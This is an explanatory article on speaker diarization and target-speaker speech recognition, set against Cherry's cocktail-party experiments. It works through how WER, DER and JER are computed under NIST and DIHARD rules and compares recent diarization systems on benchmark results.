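# Speaker diarization and target-speaker transcription as tests of whether AI can attend to one voice among many

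## Picking out one voice, and the terms used to test it

Speaker diarization is the task of working out who spoke when in a recording of several people. A diarization system divides the recording into stretches and labels each by speaker, without needing to know anyone's name. Target-speaker transcription is the task of writing down only what one chosen person said while other people talk. Engineers developed both mainly to get usable transcripts of meetings and other conversations. Both also bear on the older psychological question of how a listener attends to one voice among many, and on whether a machine could do the same.

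*DiPCo* (Van Segbroeck, Zaid and colleagues, 2019) describes the Dinner Party Corpus, for which Amazon recorded groups of four volunteers chatting around a table over a meal, with music playing for part of the time. Each diner wore a microphone, and five more recording devices stood around the room, one to four metres away. Suppose someone has only the recording from one of those distant devices and wants to know what the woman at the end of the table said. They have to find her voice, keep track of it when she pauses and somebody else speaks, leave out her neighbours' remarks, and work out her words.

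Amazon's transcribers had an easier job because they worked from microphones the diners wore, close to each speaker's mouth. Each transcriber first listened to about 15 seconds in which the diners identified themselves, then wrote down only the main speaker's words. The reference transcripts used to score systems on these dinners therefore come from people who attended to one voice at a time.

### Cherry's experiments

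The term "cocktail party problem" comes from Colin Cherry's *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech* (1953). Cherry asked how people recognise what one person is saying while others speak, and how an engineer could build a machine to do it. He suggested that a listener might use the direction of each voice, the speaker's lips and gestures, differences in pitch, speed and accent, and the fact that some words are likelier than others to come next.

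He then removed everything on the list except the last item by having the same speaker record two different messages on one tape. A listener could replay the tape as often as they liked and had to repeat one of the messages aloud, phrase by phrase. The task was very hard, and the listener replayed some phrases 10 to 20 times, but eventually separated the two messages almost completely. Prediction seems to have made this possible, since a listener who has caught half a sentence can guess which of two candidate words continues it. Cherry tested the idea by composing speeches out of 150 clichés, so that listeners could easily predict the next word within a cliché but not which cliché came next. Listeners recognised whole clichés at a time but took them in roughly equal numbers from both speeches, so they failed to separate the two.

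The results changed completely when Cherry played a different message into each ear through headphones. Listeners could follow either ear at will and repeated its message aloud as it arrived, which psychologists call shadowing. They spoke in a monotone and sometimes had very little idea what the passage was about, although they got every word right.

Listeners could report almost nothing about the message in the other ear. They did not notice when Cherry switched it partway through from English to German. In a further series, he varied the middle of the ignored signal and used each listener only once. Listeners always recognised normal speech as speech but could not quote any of its words. They nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's, and always noticed a steady tone. A few thought that speech played backwards was odd, while others thought it was normal. Cherry described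 these results with phrases like "nearly always" instead of counts, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of its size.

People can keep other voices out of what they repeat, but they evidently still take in some of the ignored speech. In another experiment, Cherry played the same passage into both ears with a long delay between them, and gradually shortened the delay. Nearly all listeners realised at some point that the ignored ear was getting the same words, mostly when the delay had fallen to between six and two seconds. *The cocktail-party problem revisited* (Bronkhorst, 2015), a review of the research that followed, cites brain recordings in which listeners busy with a demanding task in one ear still showed an early response to grammatical errors in the other. The review also treats the well-known case of hearing one's own name in an ignored conversation as an involuntary shift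 of attention. A transcript shows only what was written down, so it can test only whether the other voices stayed out of the output.

Bronkhorst also concludes that listeners find it easier to keep their attention on a place than on a voice. In one of the reviewed studies, listeners heard three phrases at once from different directions, and their scores were 10 to 40 percentage points lower when they didn't know where the right one would come from. A recording from a single microphone preserves almost no information about direction, so it removes the cue that people follow most easily.

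### Four abilities

Attending to a voice can be split into four abilities. Picking the voice out means telling which sounds at a given moment belong to that person. Following it over time means staying with that person through pauses, changes of turn and interruptions. Keeping other voices out means leaving everyone else's words out of the result. Understanding means grasping what the person said well enough, for example, to answer a question about it.

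This split is a practical way to compare tests, not an established theory. Cherry did not use it, and Bronkhorst divides the research into how sounds mask one another, how the ear groups them, and how attention selects among them. The four abilities also depend on each other. Understanding helps with the other three, because a listener who knows what a sentence is about can fill gaps. Bronkhorst estimates that people correctly supply 70 to 90% of the words missing from short everyday sentences. A correct word in a transcript may therefore have been guessed rather than heard.

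Still, a listener can have some of these abilities without the others, as Cherry's experiments show. The listener who heard two streams of clichés picked out phrases perfectly well but could not follow either speaker. The listener who shadowed a difficult passage showed the first three abilities nearly without error but could show hardly any of the fourth. At the dinner table, software might label every stretch of the woman's speech correctly and still write her neighbour's words under her name whenever the two talk at once.

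### Counting wrong words

Speech recognition means turning speech into text. Its standard score is the word error rate, or WER, which compares a system's text with a correct transcript, the reference. The scorer finds the smallest number of single-word changes that turns one text into the other. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) gives the usual formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. If a diner says "please pass the salt to Anna" and the system writes "please pass salt to Hannah now", it makes one error of each kind against a six-word reference, so WER is 3/6, or 50%.

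Nothing limits the number of insertions, so WER can exceed 100%. If the chosen speaker says only "yes", and the system writes "yes" followed by a neighbour's "the music is too loud", the five insertions against one reference word give a WER of 500%. In a recording of several people, a failure to keep other voices out can therefore show up as insertions, but insertions also have other causes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which breaks down the errors of current dictation systems, reports that Google's Gemini had 2.1% wrong words, 1.1% missing and 3.7% extra for English in a quiet room, measured against a script. Extra words made up more than half of the total error, even though this was ordinary dictation without a group of other speakers. WER counts an extra word the same way whether or not another person said it.

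Microphone position has a large effect on WER. The speaker wears a close-talk microphone, while a far-field microphone stands elsewhere in the room, where it also picks up echo, noise and everyone else. On the test dinners, the 2019 baseline system of Van Segbroeck and colleagues had a WER of about 42% on close-talk recordings and 78% on far-field recordings of the same speech.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, note that the best systems match or beat people on several standard sets of close-talk speech by a single speaker, while far-field conversation remains hard. As of November 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Speaker Conditioning for Diarization-Guided Target-Speaker ASR*, report an average error of 15.6% over four sets of meeting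 recordings, under a variant of WER that also penalises words credited to the wrong person and counts characters for Chinese. (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.)

Conversation is hard partly because of overlap, the time during which two or more people speak at once. According to Cornell and colleagues, overlap fills 24.9% of the running time of the test dinners from Amazon's corpus. It fills 43.5% of one part of CHiME-6, a collection of dinner parties in people's homes. Overlap includes interruptions, where a second person starts just before the first has finished, and backchannels, the brief "mm-hmm" or "yeah" of a listener. Each is short, but they happen often enough to add up.

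### Labelling everybody or following one person

Most systems tell voices apart using a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a voice. A neural network trained on many speakers computes the list from a stretch of speech, and two stretches from the same person give similar lists. In a toy example with three numbers, the woman's voice might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), and two later stretches of the recording might give (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The cosine of the angle between the lists, a common measure of similarity, is 0.99 for the first stretch and 0.33 for the second, so the first is probably hers. Real embeddings are much longer.

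Diarization can use such comparisons without prior knowledge of the people in the room. As Aalto University's *Speaker Diarization* explains, a typical system separates speech from non-speech, finds the points where the speaker changes, and groups the resulting segments by voice. The usual score, the diarization error rate, measures how much speaking time the system got wrong. The output does not include the words spoken or the speakers' identities. *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) covers matching generic labels such as "Participant A" to actual people, which requires stored samples of known voices and, in the paper's system, a list of the people expected in the session.

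In target-speaker transcription, the system has to know whom to follow before it can write anything. It often learns this from an enrolment recording, a short sample of the person's voice. *Unified Target-Speaker ASR with Text and Enrollment Speech Cues* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rules out the case with no cue, because the mixture alone does not determine which speaker to transcribe. The cue can also be a phrase that the person is known to say somewhere in the recording, such as the wake word of a voice assistant.

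The choice of cue can change the score a lot. Mei and colleagues tested one model on 30,000 mixtures of two separately recorded voices. It got 29.1% of characters wrong with an enrolment recording alone, 17.3% with a known five-character phrase, and 8.8% with both. The 29.1% figure somewhat exaggerates the difference between cues, because the model had always received both in training, and a system built for enrolment recordings alone got 15.5% wrong. Even so, a poor score may mean that the system failed to identify the target speaker rather than misheard them.

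The two tasks can also be combined. In *Pandemonium* (2026), a diarization system first finds the speakers, and then a single recogniser runs once for each speaker, transcribing only that person. For every moment, the recogniser receives the probabilities that nobody is speaking, that only the target is, that only others are, and that the target and others are speaking at once. Errors in the diarization carry over into the transcription. Wang and colleagues therefore add information about the target's voice, taken from elsewhere in the session, and find that it helps most where the diarization has missed the target or swapped two speakers.

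Audio language models, which are large language models that take sound as input and answer in text or speech, can attempt the whole task in one step. *Thinking in cocktail party* (2025) gives samples of the written reasoning for such a model. In one, the audio consists of three seconds of enrolment speech by a man, three seconds of silence, and then a man and a woman talking at once. The reasoning notes the sex of each speaker, rates the man's similarity to the enrolment voice at 4 and the woman's at 2, selects the man, and transcribes his seven words. These steps show how the voice is picked out, although they may not match what the model computed. The example is also easy, because Cherry's listeners noticed the difference between a man's and a woman's voice even in the ear they were ignoring. It barely tests following a voice over time, since the man speaks for only about three seconds.

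Nobody designed either task as a test of attention. NIST, the US standards institute whose evaluations made diarization a scored task in the 2000s, described its goal as transcripts "more readable by humans and more useful for machines". The builders of target-speaker systems do borrow from psychology. *World's first technology for extracting the speech of a target speaker* (2018), an announcement by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, introduces its method by referring to human selective hearing. In a 2025 interview, the NTT researcher Marc Delcroix described the aim of the work as "computational selective hearing". That is what they hope to imitate, but both tasks are still scored by counting minutes and words.

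How much a score shows about attention therefore depends on what the recording required of the system. In the test dinners from Amazon's corpus, one person speaks alone for 65.7% of the time. A system that cannot separate simultaneous voices could label nearly all of that speech correctly, provided it could tell the four diners apart.

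## Timing who spoke when, 2002 to 2009

A diarization system's score on a dinner conversation depends on how the scorer counts time. Researchers still mostly count it the way NIST did in its Rich Transcription evaluations, a series of public tests that ran from 2002 to 2009. For each round, NIST released recordings and written rules, research groups submitted their systems' output, and NIST scored all of it with the same software.

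### From one caller to everyone in the room

Before this series began, NIST's speaker recognition evaluations included a task that was closer to following one chosen voice. In this task, called speaker tracking, a system had to find when a specified person was talking during a phone call. NIST (2001) ran it alongside speaker segmentation, where the system had to mark when each of several unknown people was talking. NIST (2002) dropped tracking because it seemed to attract less interesting research and had less obvious uses. Segmentation continued, and NIST (2003) moved it into the Rich Transcription evaluations as diarization.

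The first recordings were mostly news broadcasts and telephone calls, because NIST initially ran the series for a programme on those two kinds of speech at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2002 Rich Transcription Broadcast News and Conversational Telephone Speech* contains much of the 2002 test material: six news excerpts of about ten minutes each, broadcast in December 1998, and five-minute excerpts from 60 phone conversations. The organisers later dropped diarization of phone calls from the evaluations because they considered the task "degenerate", probably because each caller was on a separate channel, which left almost nothing to sort out.

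Meetings were much harder. NIST tried them in 2002 with only two participating teams, and built a fuller test two years later. *The Rich Transcription 2004 Spring Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Garofolo, Laprun and Fiscus, 2004) describes eight 11-minute excerpts from four institutions, with three to ten people in the room. The meetings included focus groups, discussion groups and technical working meetings. Most were recorded with several distant microphones, and systems could use all of them. From 2005, according to NIST, the recordings included lectures as well as conference-room meetings. The 2007 round added coffee breaks, when people got up and walked around.

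Real meetings have more interruptions than news broadcasts, but the eight conference meetings in the 2007 test were still fairly orderly. Six of them had exactly four participants. Two of the eight were about designing a remote control, and two others were problem-solving exercises.

### The diarization error rate

The standard score, the diarization error rate or DER, dates from NIST's *The Rich Transcription Spring 2003 (RT-03S) Evaluation Plan* (2003):

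DER = (missed speech + false alarms + confusion) / total reference speaking time

Missed speech is time when the system reported too few speakers. False alarms are time when it reported too many. Confusion is time when it gave a speaker the wrong label.

A system's speaker labels, such as "S1" and "S2", are arbitrary, so the scorer has to match them to real speakers before it can decide which are wrong. It pairs each label with at most one speaker and each speaker with at most one label, choosing the pairing with the most shared speaking time over the whole recording. In its 2002 plan, NIST called an early version of this the "maximally felicitous" mapping. With four speakers and four labels, there are 24 complete pairings. In *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo say the best pairing is found with the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm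 for assignment problems.

In the reference for an example 45-second recording, A speaks from 0 to 20 s, B from 18 to 30 s, A again from 30 to 40 s, and C from 40 to 44 s. The system reports S1 from 0 to 20 s, S2 from 20 to 30 s, and S1 again from 30 to 45 s. S1 overlaps with A for 30 s, B for 2 s and C for 4 s. S2 overlaps only with B, for 10 s. The best pairing is therefore S1 with A and S2 with B, which covers 40 s and leaves no label for C.

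The scorer then cuts the recording wherever a real or reported speaker starts or stops, so that nothing changes within a piece:

| Time | Really speaking | System's label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 s | A | S1 (= A) | none |
| 18–20 s | A and B | S1 (= A) | 2 s missed |
| 20–30 s | B | S2 (= B) | none |
| 30–40 s | A | S1 (= A) | none |
| 40–44 s | C | S1 (= A) | 4 s confusion |
| 44–45 s | nobody | S1 (= A) | 1 s false alarm |

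For each piece, NIST's formula multiplies the duration by max(N_ref, N_sys) − N_correct, where N_ref is the number of people speaking, N_sys is the number the system reports, and N_correct is the number it identifies correctly. For the piece from 18 to 20 s, this gives 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 s. The errors add up to 7 s.

The denominator is the sum of duration × N_ref. Here it is 46 s, although somebody is talking for only 44 s, because the two seconds of overlap count once for A and once for B. Each person's speech thus carries the same weight whether or not somebody else is talking, and a system that outputs nothing gets a DER of exactly 100%. The DER for the example is 7/46, or 15.2%.

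A system's DER can exceed 100%, because false alarms add to the errors but not to the total speech time in the denominator. If one person speaks for 10 s in a minute of music and the system marks the whole minute as that person's speech, the 50 s of false alarm give a DER of 500%.

The output in the example omits C entirely, but this accounts for only 4 of the 46 seconds, or 8.7 percentage points of DER. DER weights people by how much they talk, so a quiet participant hardly affects it. NIST's software also calculated a version weighted by speaker, but NIST left it out of the official measures. The Jaccard error rate, a later score, averages over speakers.

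Unlike the 2002 measure, DER also doesn't include a comparison with a trivial system. In 2002, NIST divided each system's cost by the cost of guessing that one person did all the talking. That guess has a DER of 16/46, or 34.8%, in the example, but it would have a DER of 10% in a talk where one person has 90% of the speaking time and nobody overlaps. Scores from different kinds of recording are therefore hard to compare without knowing how evenly people shared the time.

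### The collar and the overlap rule

Over the years, NIST changed the rules for DER, mostly on whether to score the time close to a speaker boundary and whether to include overlapping speech in the main score. The unscored margin around each boundary is called the collar.

| Year | Recordings for diarization | Collar on each side | Overlap in main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | News, phone calls | None | No |
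| 2004 | Meetings | 0.25 s | No |
| 2006 | Conference and lecture rooms | 0.25 s | Yes |
| 2007 | Conference and lecture rooms, coffee breaks | 0.25 s | Yes |
| 2009 | Conference rooms | 0.25 s | Yes |

The same system output scores considerably better under the 2004 rules. The scorer drops everything within 0.25 s of a reference boundary, along with the overlap between 18 and 20 s. That leaves 17.5 s and 9.5 s of A, 9.5 s of B and 3.5 s of C, or 40 s in all. The errors are now 3.5 s of confusion and 0.75 s of false alarm, so DER is 4.25/40, or 10.6%. Excluding only the overlap would have given 11.9%, and applying only the collar would have given 13.4%.

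In 2003 NIST assumed that the reference times were correct and allowed no collar. For the 2004 meetings it had no forced alignments, in which software matches a known transcript to the audio to find when each word occurs. NIST's *Spring 2004 (RT-04S) Rich Transcription Meeting Recognition Evaluation Plan* (2004) therefore introduced the collar to allow for errors in the human timings. NIST's *Spring 2006 (RT-06S) Rich Transcription Meeting Recognition Evaluation Plan* (2006) added another reason, which is that it is unclear when speech begins in a word that starts with a stop consonant. To say "pass", a speaker silently closes the lips and then releases them, and annotators can reasonably disagree about which moment is the start. From 2007 NIST built its references from forced alignments but kept the collar.

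In *Analysis of Phonetic Dependence of Segmentation Errors in Speaker Diarization*, McKnight, Hogg and Naylor measured how much the collar changes the error rate. They ran one system on about 11 minutes of a four-person meeting and gave it the true speech boundaries. Its DER was 8.79% with a 0.25 s collar and 20.03% without one. Within the collars alone, it was 40.62%. Some of that error probably comes from imprecise annotation, but conversation is also hardest to follow when the speaker changes.

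The collar excludes more of a lively conversation from scoring than of a slow one. The reference for those 11 minutes had 333 stretches of speech. Each has two boundaries, with half a second of collar around each boundary, so the unscored time could come to as much as 333 s out of 713 s, though many of the collars overlap. A "yeah" lasting less than half a second falls inside its own collars and can't affect the score. Overlaps that short also went unscored, even after NIST brought overlap into the main score in 2006, because an overlap always begins and ends at a speaker's boundary.

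McKnight and colleagues nevertheless argue against simply abolishing the collar. They had two references for the same 11 minutes, one with 333 stretches and a coarser one with 200. When they gave the system the coarse boundaries and scored it against the coarse reference, DER was 11.51% with the usual collar. When they gave it the better, finer boundaries but kept the coarse reference, DER rose to 19.39%. They also found that the ends of utterances are harder to place than the beginnings, so a collar of one fixed width isn't ideal either.

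NIST gave a more practical reason for leaving out overlap in 2004, which was to be consistent with how it scored words. The word-scoring software could compare a system's transcript with only one stream of reference words at a time, so it skipped any segment in which people overlapped. Garofolo and colleagues report that these segments contained 78% of the words in the 2004 test, though not all of those words were simultaneous, since one overlapping word excluded a whole segment. In diarization scoring, the rule removed only the overlapping time. It also suited the usual diarization method of the period, which could report only one speaker at a time.

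The best 2004 system on the main, multi-microphone test had a DER of 23.54% on non-overlapping speech and 37.53% on overlapping speech. The official score left out overlapping speech, so it made the system look much better at handling meetings than it was.

Anyone computing DER today can still apply a collar and ignore overlap. Ryant and Dawalatabad, in *speechbrain.utils.DER module*, document a SpeechBrain function that still runs NIST's scoring script and offers both options, with a default collar of 0.25 s. Oexle, Kondrat and Yoshioka (2026), in *DER vs. cpWER*, call DER the standard diarization metric but argue for a word-based score instead.

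### Cutting up the recording and grouping the pieces

The classic diarization method detects speech, cuts it where the voice seems to change, and clusters the pieces by speaker. It works on numbers computed from the audio. In the experiment by McKnight and colleagues, for instance, the software computed 19 numbers for each 30-millisecond window of sound, starting a new window every 10 milliseconds.

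Before clustering, the system also needs a description of the voice in each piece. In the 2000s this was usually a Gaussian mixture model, which statistically represents the range of sounds in the piece. Later systems used speaker embeddings, computed at first with statistical methods and then with neural networks.

Clustering usually runs from the bottom up. Aalto University describes a common version, in which the system starts with more groups than there are people and compares every pair. For each pair it calculates how well one model explains the two groups together, minus how well two separate models explain them:

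score(i, j) = log-likelihood of i and j under one joint model − log-likelihood of i under its own model − log-likelihood of j under its own model

A high score means that little is lost by treating the two as one person. The system merges the pair with the highest score, fits a model to the new group, recalculates, and repeats. It stops when no pair scores above zero. This rule determines the number of speakers, so the number does not have to be set in advance.

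In the A/B/C example, suppose the cuts fall at 20, 30 and 40 s, giving four pieces, and take the following scores as invented. The pieces from 0–20 s and 30–40 s are both A's and might score +50 together, so the system merges them. C's short piece has little speech from which to build a good model, so it might score +5 with A's group and be merged too. If B's piece then scores −80 with the rest, the system stops with two speakers and has missed C. A stopping rule that is slightly too lenient can miss a speaker in this way, while one that is too strict splits one person into two speakers.

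Both kinds of mistake appeared in the 2007 results. The best system on the conference meetings, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), had a DER of 8.5%, about half the previous year's best of 16.6%. The next best had 15.3%, and the other four were between 22% and 26%. According to Fiscus and colleagues, ICSI found the right number of speakers in seven of the eight meetings. The French laboratory LIMSI was marginally better than ICSI at telling speech from non-speech, but its system found an average of 12.3 speakers per meeting when the true average was 4.4, and its DER was 26.1%. Deciding which pieces belonged to the same person was evidently the larger problem. Fiscus and colleagues also concluded that the test meetings varied too little in size. A system that always guessed four speakers would have been right for six of the eight meetings.

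The method cannot represent two people talking at once. Each piece goes into one group, and each group has one label, so every moment gets at most one speaker. In the example, A and B both speak from 18 to 20 s, so whichever one the system picks, it misses the other. Shorter pieces or better voice models don't solve this.

Even a perfect system that labels only one speaker at a time has a lower limit on its DER, because it misses speech in every overlap. In the test dinners from Amazon's corpus, one person is speaking 65.7% of the time and speakers overlap 24.9% of the time. If every overlap involved only two people, the speaking time added up across speakers would be 65.7 + 2 × 24.9 = 115.5% of the recording time. The system would miss 24.9 of those 115.5 points, giving a DER of 21.6% without a collar. Overlaps of three or four people would raise it further.

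### What DER measures of the four abilities

DER mainly measures how well a system follows voices over time. The matching step covers the whole recording, so a system has to recognise a speaker who returns after a silence. If the system in the example had given a new label, S3, to everything after 30 s, the best pairing would match S3 with C, and the 10 s of A's second turn would count as confusion. DER would rise from 15.2% to 13/46, or 28.3%, even though the system had detected the same speech.

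Timing who spoke when is a weak test of picking out one voice. When one person is talking, only noise competes with their voice, so the skill is tested only where speakers overlap, and the main score left out those stretches until 2006. The task barely tests whether a system can keep other voices out, because a system can label an overlap correctly and still mix up the words, as in the dinner-table case.

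DER gives no evidence of understanding either. The rules allowed systems to use a speech recogniser to help find the speakers, but nobody scored the text as part of diarization. In 2007, NIST added a separate task that scored words and speakers together.

DER also doesn't involve a chosen person. Under NIST's *The 2009 (RT-09) Rich Transcription Meeting Recognition Evaluation Plan* (2009), systems working from distant microphones couldn't know in advance how many people were present or anything else about them, which ruled out an enrolment recording. The scorer matches S1 to A afterwards, using the reference. Someone who wants to follow A has to make that match without the reference, and someone who wants to follow C would find no label for C in the example's output.

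## Counting overlap and quiet speakers, 2018 to 2026

NIST's series ended in 2009, and no major evaluation included diarization for the next eight years. Research groups picked their own recordings, some of phone calls and others of news or meetings. Most kept the quarter-second collar and went back to leaving overlap out of the score. Ryant, Church and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Second DIHARD Diarization Challenge* that this may have made systems look better than they were, because short turns and overlap are common in conversation. They mention a diarization service that IBM released in 2017, which worked well on simple cases but poorly on customers' own recordings, especially on overlaps, backchannels and short turns.

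The DIHARD challenges began in spring 2018 with recordings chosen to be difficult. The organisers kept DER as the main score but dropped the collar and counted all overlapping speech. The excerpts, mostly five to ten minutes long, included audiobooks, arguments before the US Supreme Court, clinical interviews with children, web videos and conversations in noisy restaurants. Teams could enter a track where the organisers supplied the times when anybody was speaking, or one where the system had to find them itself.

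The best DER in 2018 was 23.73% with the speech times supplied and 35.51% without them. *The Third DIHARD Diarization Challenge* (Ryant, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reports that these had fallen to 13.45% and 19.37% by the third challenge, in 2020. In the meantime, the organisers had removed recordings of small children, one of the two hardest categories in 2018, and added two-person phone calls. But they also saw improvement in categories that had stayed the same, such as courtroom and meeting recordings, so most of the gain is probably real.

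The improvement was uneven. With speech times supplied, the median DER in 2020 was below 10% for six of the eleven categories, nearly all of which had one or two speakers. For meetings, web videos and restaurants it was between 35% and 45%. Ryant and colleagues attribute part of the progress to better handling of overlap and to target-speaker voice activity detection, which takes a description of one person's voice and estimates when that person is talking. This technique brings diarization closer to following a chosen voice, although the system still gets the description from its own first attempt at sorting the speakers.

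### The Jaccard error rate

DER barely registers the loss of a quiet participant, so the organisers added a second score in 2019. The Jaccard error rate, or JER, starts like DER by pairing each real speaker with at most one system label. Ryant, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan*, then define an error for each speaker:

speaker's error = (false alarm + missed speech) / time when the speaker, the paired label or both are active

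False alarm here is any time the label is active while its speaker is silent, even if somebody else is talking. A speaker without a label gets an error of 100%. JER is the unweighted average of these errors over the real speakers, however much each of them said.

In the 45-second example with A, B and C, the system's label S1 covered all of A's speech but also C's four seconds and one second of silence. S2 missed the first two seconds of B's speech, and C had no separate label.

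| Speaker | Label | Speaker or label active | Mismatch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S1 | 35 s | 5 s | 14.3% |
| B | S2 | 12 s | 2 s | 16.7% |
| C | none | 4 s | 4 s | 100% |

JER averages 43.7%, compared with a DER of 15.2% for the same output. DER is more useful for judging how much of the conversation has the right label, while JER is better when every participant needs to appear in the result, such as when a doctor sees a talkative parent and a quiet child.

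The two scores can also rank systems in opposite orders. A second system that labels everything after 30 seconds as S3 has a much worse DER (28.3%) but a slightly better JER (41.1%), because C's error falls from 100% to 73.3% while A's rises only to 33.3%.

JER has flaws too. If a minute of music follows the example and the first system labels it as a new speaker, DER rises to 67/46, or 146%, but JER stays at 43.7% because it averages only over real people, and the new label shares no time with any of them. JER also gives a lot of weight to people who speak very little. If someone's only words in a meeting are a half-second "yeah", and the system marks it a quarter of a second late, that person's error is 0.5/0.75, or 67%. The same delay in five minutes of continuous speech adds about 0.2%.

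JER is usually higher than DER, particularly when one person dominates the recording. The baseline system for the 2019 challenge had a DER of 25.99% and a JER of 59.51% when it was given the speech times. It got more than half wrong for the average participant, though a reader who saw only the DER might think it handled three quarters of the conversation. The gap was smaller on that challenge's dinner-party recordings, where the DER was 50.85% and the JER was 65.91%.

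### Marking two speakers at once

Scoring overlap in full penalized systems that sort pieces of the recording into groups, since each piece can have only one label. End-to-end neural diarization removes that limit by using a neural network that decides separately for each speaker whether they are talking in each short frame of audio. In the example, it should mark A and B as talking at 19 seconds, but not C. *Encoder-Decoder Based Attractors for End-to-End Neural Diarization* (2021) describes a system of this kind that worked in steps of 50 milliseconds on its harder test sets.

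Training such a network raises the permutation problem. The network has a fixed set of output columns, and nothing in the audio determines which one belongs to A. Suppose A is talking alone and the network gives a probability of 0.1 in column one and 0.9 in column two. The penalty is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct answer in each column. If the training software assigns column one to A, the penalty is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.1, or 4.6. If it assigns column two to A, the penalty is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.9, or 0.2. The wrong assignment would therefore heavily penalize a good answer.

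One solution is to try all the orderings and train on the one with the smallest penalty. The same ordering applies to the whole training excerpt, so a network that swaps A and B halfway through still gets a high penalty. Four speakers have 24 orderings and eight have 40,320, but a matching method like the one used for DER avoids checking them all.

The other solution is to assign columns in the order people first speak, so A is always column one, B column two and C column three. NVIDIA's Sortformer works this way. Its second version also stores information about each voice in order of arrival, which helps it keep each person in the same column throughout a long recording. Both versions have only four columns, so neither can give a fifth speaker a separate one.

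Many current systems combine the two approaches, using a network for short windows and grouping by voice for the whole recording. *Efficient and Robust Speaker Diarization via Structured Pruning of Self-Supervised Models* (Han, Pálka and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DiariZen, which comes mainly from Brno University of Technology. DiariZen splits the audio into overlapping windows of up to 16 seconds and finds up to four speakers in each. It then computes an embedding for each speaker in each window and groups the embeddings across windows, so that someone who speaks in the first minute and again in the tenth gets the same label both times.

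For each frame, DiariZen's network picks one class from a list of speaker combinations instead of deciding separately whether each person is speaking. With four speakers and at most two talking at once, there are 11 classes: silence, four single speakers and six pairs. Allowing up to four to talk at once makes 16. Han and colleagues found that going from 11 to 16 classes cut DER from 12.5% to 10.8% on AliMeeting, a set of Mandarin meetings with a lot of overlap, mainly because the system missed less speech. On NOTSOFAR-1, a set of English meetings, DER fell from 17.9% to 16.7%. It hardly changed on the other six test sets.

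This is better evidence that a system can pick out one voice than older systems could give, because the network has to detect a second person talking underneath the first. It still doesn't have to separate what the two are saying.

Quiet speakers remain difficult at the grouping stage. An embedding computed from a second of speech describes a voice poorly. In *VBx for End-to-End Neural and Clustering-based Diarization*, Pálka, Han and colleagues (2025) found that such embeddings often formed a group of their own, creating a speaker who didn't exist. They instead form groups only from the longer samples, then assign the short ones to those groups. With a threshold of 1.6 seconds, average DER over eight test sets fell from 13.9% to 13.0%.

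They also tried a threshold of 4 seconds on three sets of meetings, where it worked well, but they warn that it can discard most of what the less dominant speakers say. C in the example speaks for exactly four seconds and could not form a group under that threshold, so C's words would get someone else's label or none.

Pálka and colleagues also report the average error in the number of speakers. DiariZen was off by 0.78 speakers per recording with its original grouping method and 0.38 with the new one. On VoxConverse, a collection of online videos with up to 21 speakers, it was still off by about one. The measure is useful but can hide mistakes, since a system that merges two people and splits a third into two still gets the number right.

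### Results in 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems, one in two configurations, on 196.6 hours of audio in English, Mandarin, German, Japanese and Spanish. The systems were not tuned, and the scoring included overlap but allowed a 0.25 s collar. In the table, AMI consists of four-person business meetings in English, and CALLHOME consists of phone calls. Pyannote is a widely used open-source system, and pyannoteAI is the related commercial service.

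| DER, 0.25 s collar | AliMeeting | AMI | CALLHOME | VoxConverse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyannoteAI | 15.5% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| DiariZen | 11.5% | 23.7% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Sortformer v2, streaming | 7.0% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| pyannote 3.1 | 17.1% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |

No system was best on every dataset. Sortformer's error rate was less than half of pyannoteAI's on the Mandarin meetings but nearly three times pyannoteAI's on VoxConverse, where most of the audio has five or more speakers.

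Missed speech was the largest type of error for nearly every system, ahead of confusion between speakers. The missed stretches averaged about 350 milliseconds, but utterances under half a second long in the reference accounted for less than 5% of the errors. Lanzendörfer and colleagues conclude that systems mostly misplace the start and end of longer utterances and seldom miss short ones entirely.

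The collar may be partly responsible for that finding, because it excludes utterances shorter than half a second from scoring. If the analysis left out the same time, it could have found few errors in them. By contrast, *DIHARD again*, a Language Log post about the 2018 results, found systematically higher error rates on short segments than on long ones in two-person conversations from a challenge without a collar.

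Streaming Sortformer v2 had a DER of 10.4% with two speakers and 22.7% with five or more, as expected from a network with four speaker columns. Oddly, DiariZen and pyannoteAI had lower DERs with five or more speakers than with four. DiariZen's fell from 12.7% to 7.1%, and pyannoteAI's from 10.1% to 6.6%.

About 94% of the audio with five or more speakers comes from VoxConverse, whose television programmes and press events have only 3.5% overlap on average. People at a press event mostly wait their turn. Roughly 70% of the four-speaker audio comes from AMI and AliMeeting, where overlap averages 16% and 19%. These figures reflect the kind of conversation at least as much as the number of people in it, so they are not evidence that a crowd is easier to follow.

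Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. PyannoteAI had a DER of 6.6% on English and 14.3% on Spanish, but the English material includes VoxConverse and the Spanish consists only of phone calls. The German, Japanese and Spanish recordings are easier to compare because they all come from the same phone-call collection, and pyannoteAI's DERs on them were 8.3%, 13.8% and 14.3%. Lanzendörfer and colleagues attribute the weaker results in some languages to a shortage of annotated training data. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the calls may also differ in how much speakers overlap.

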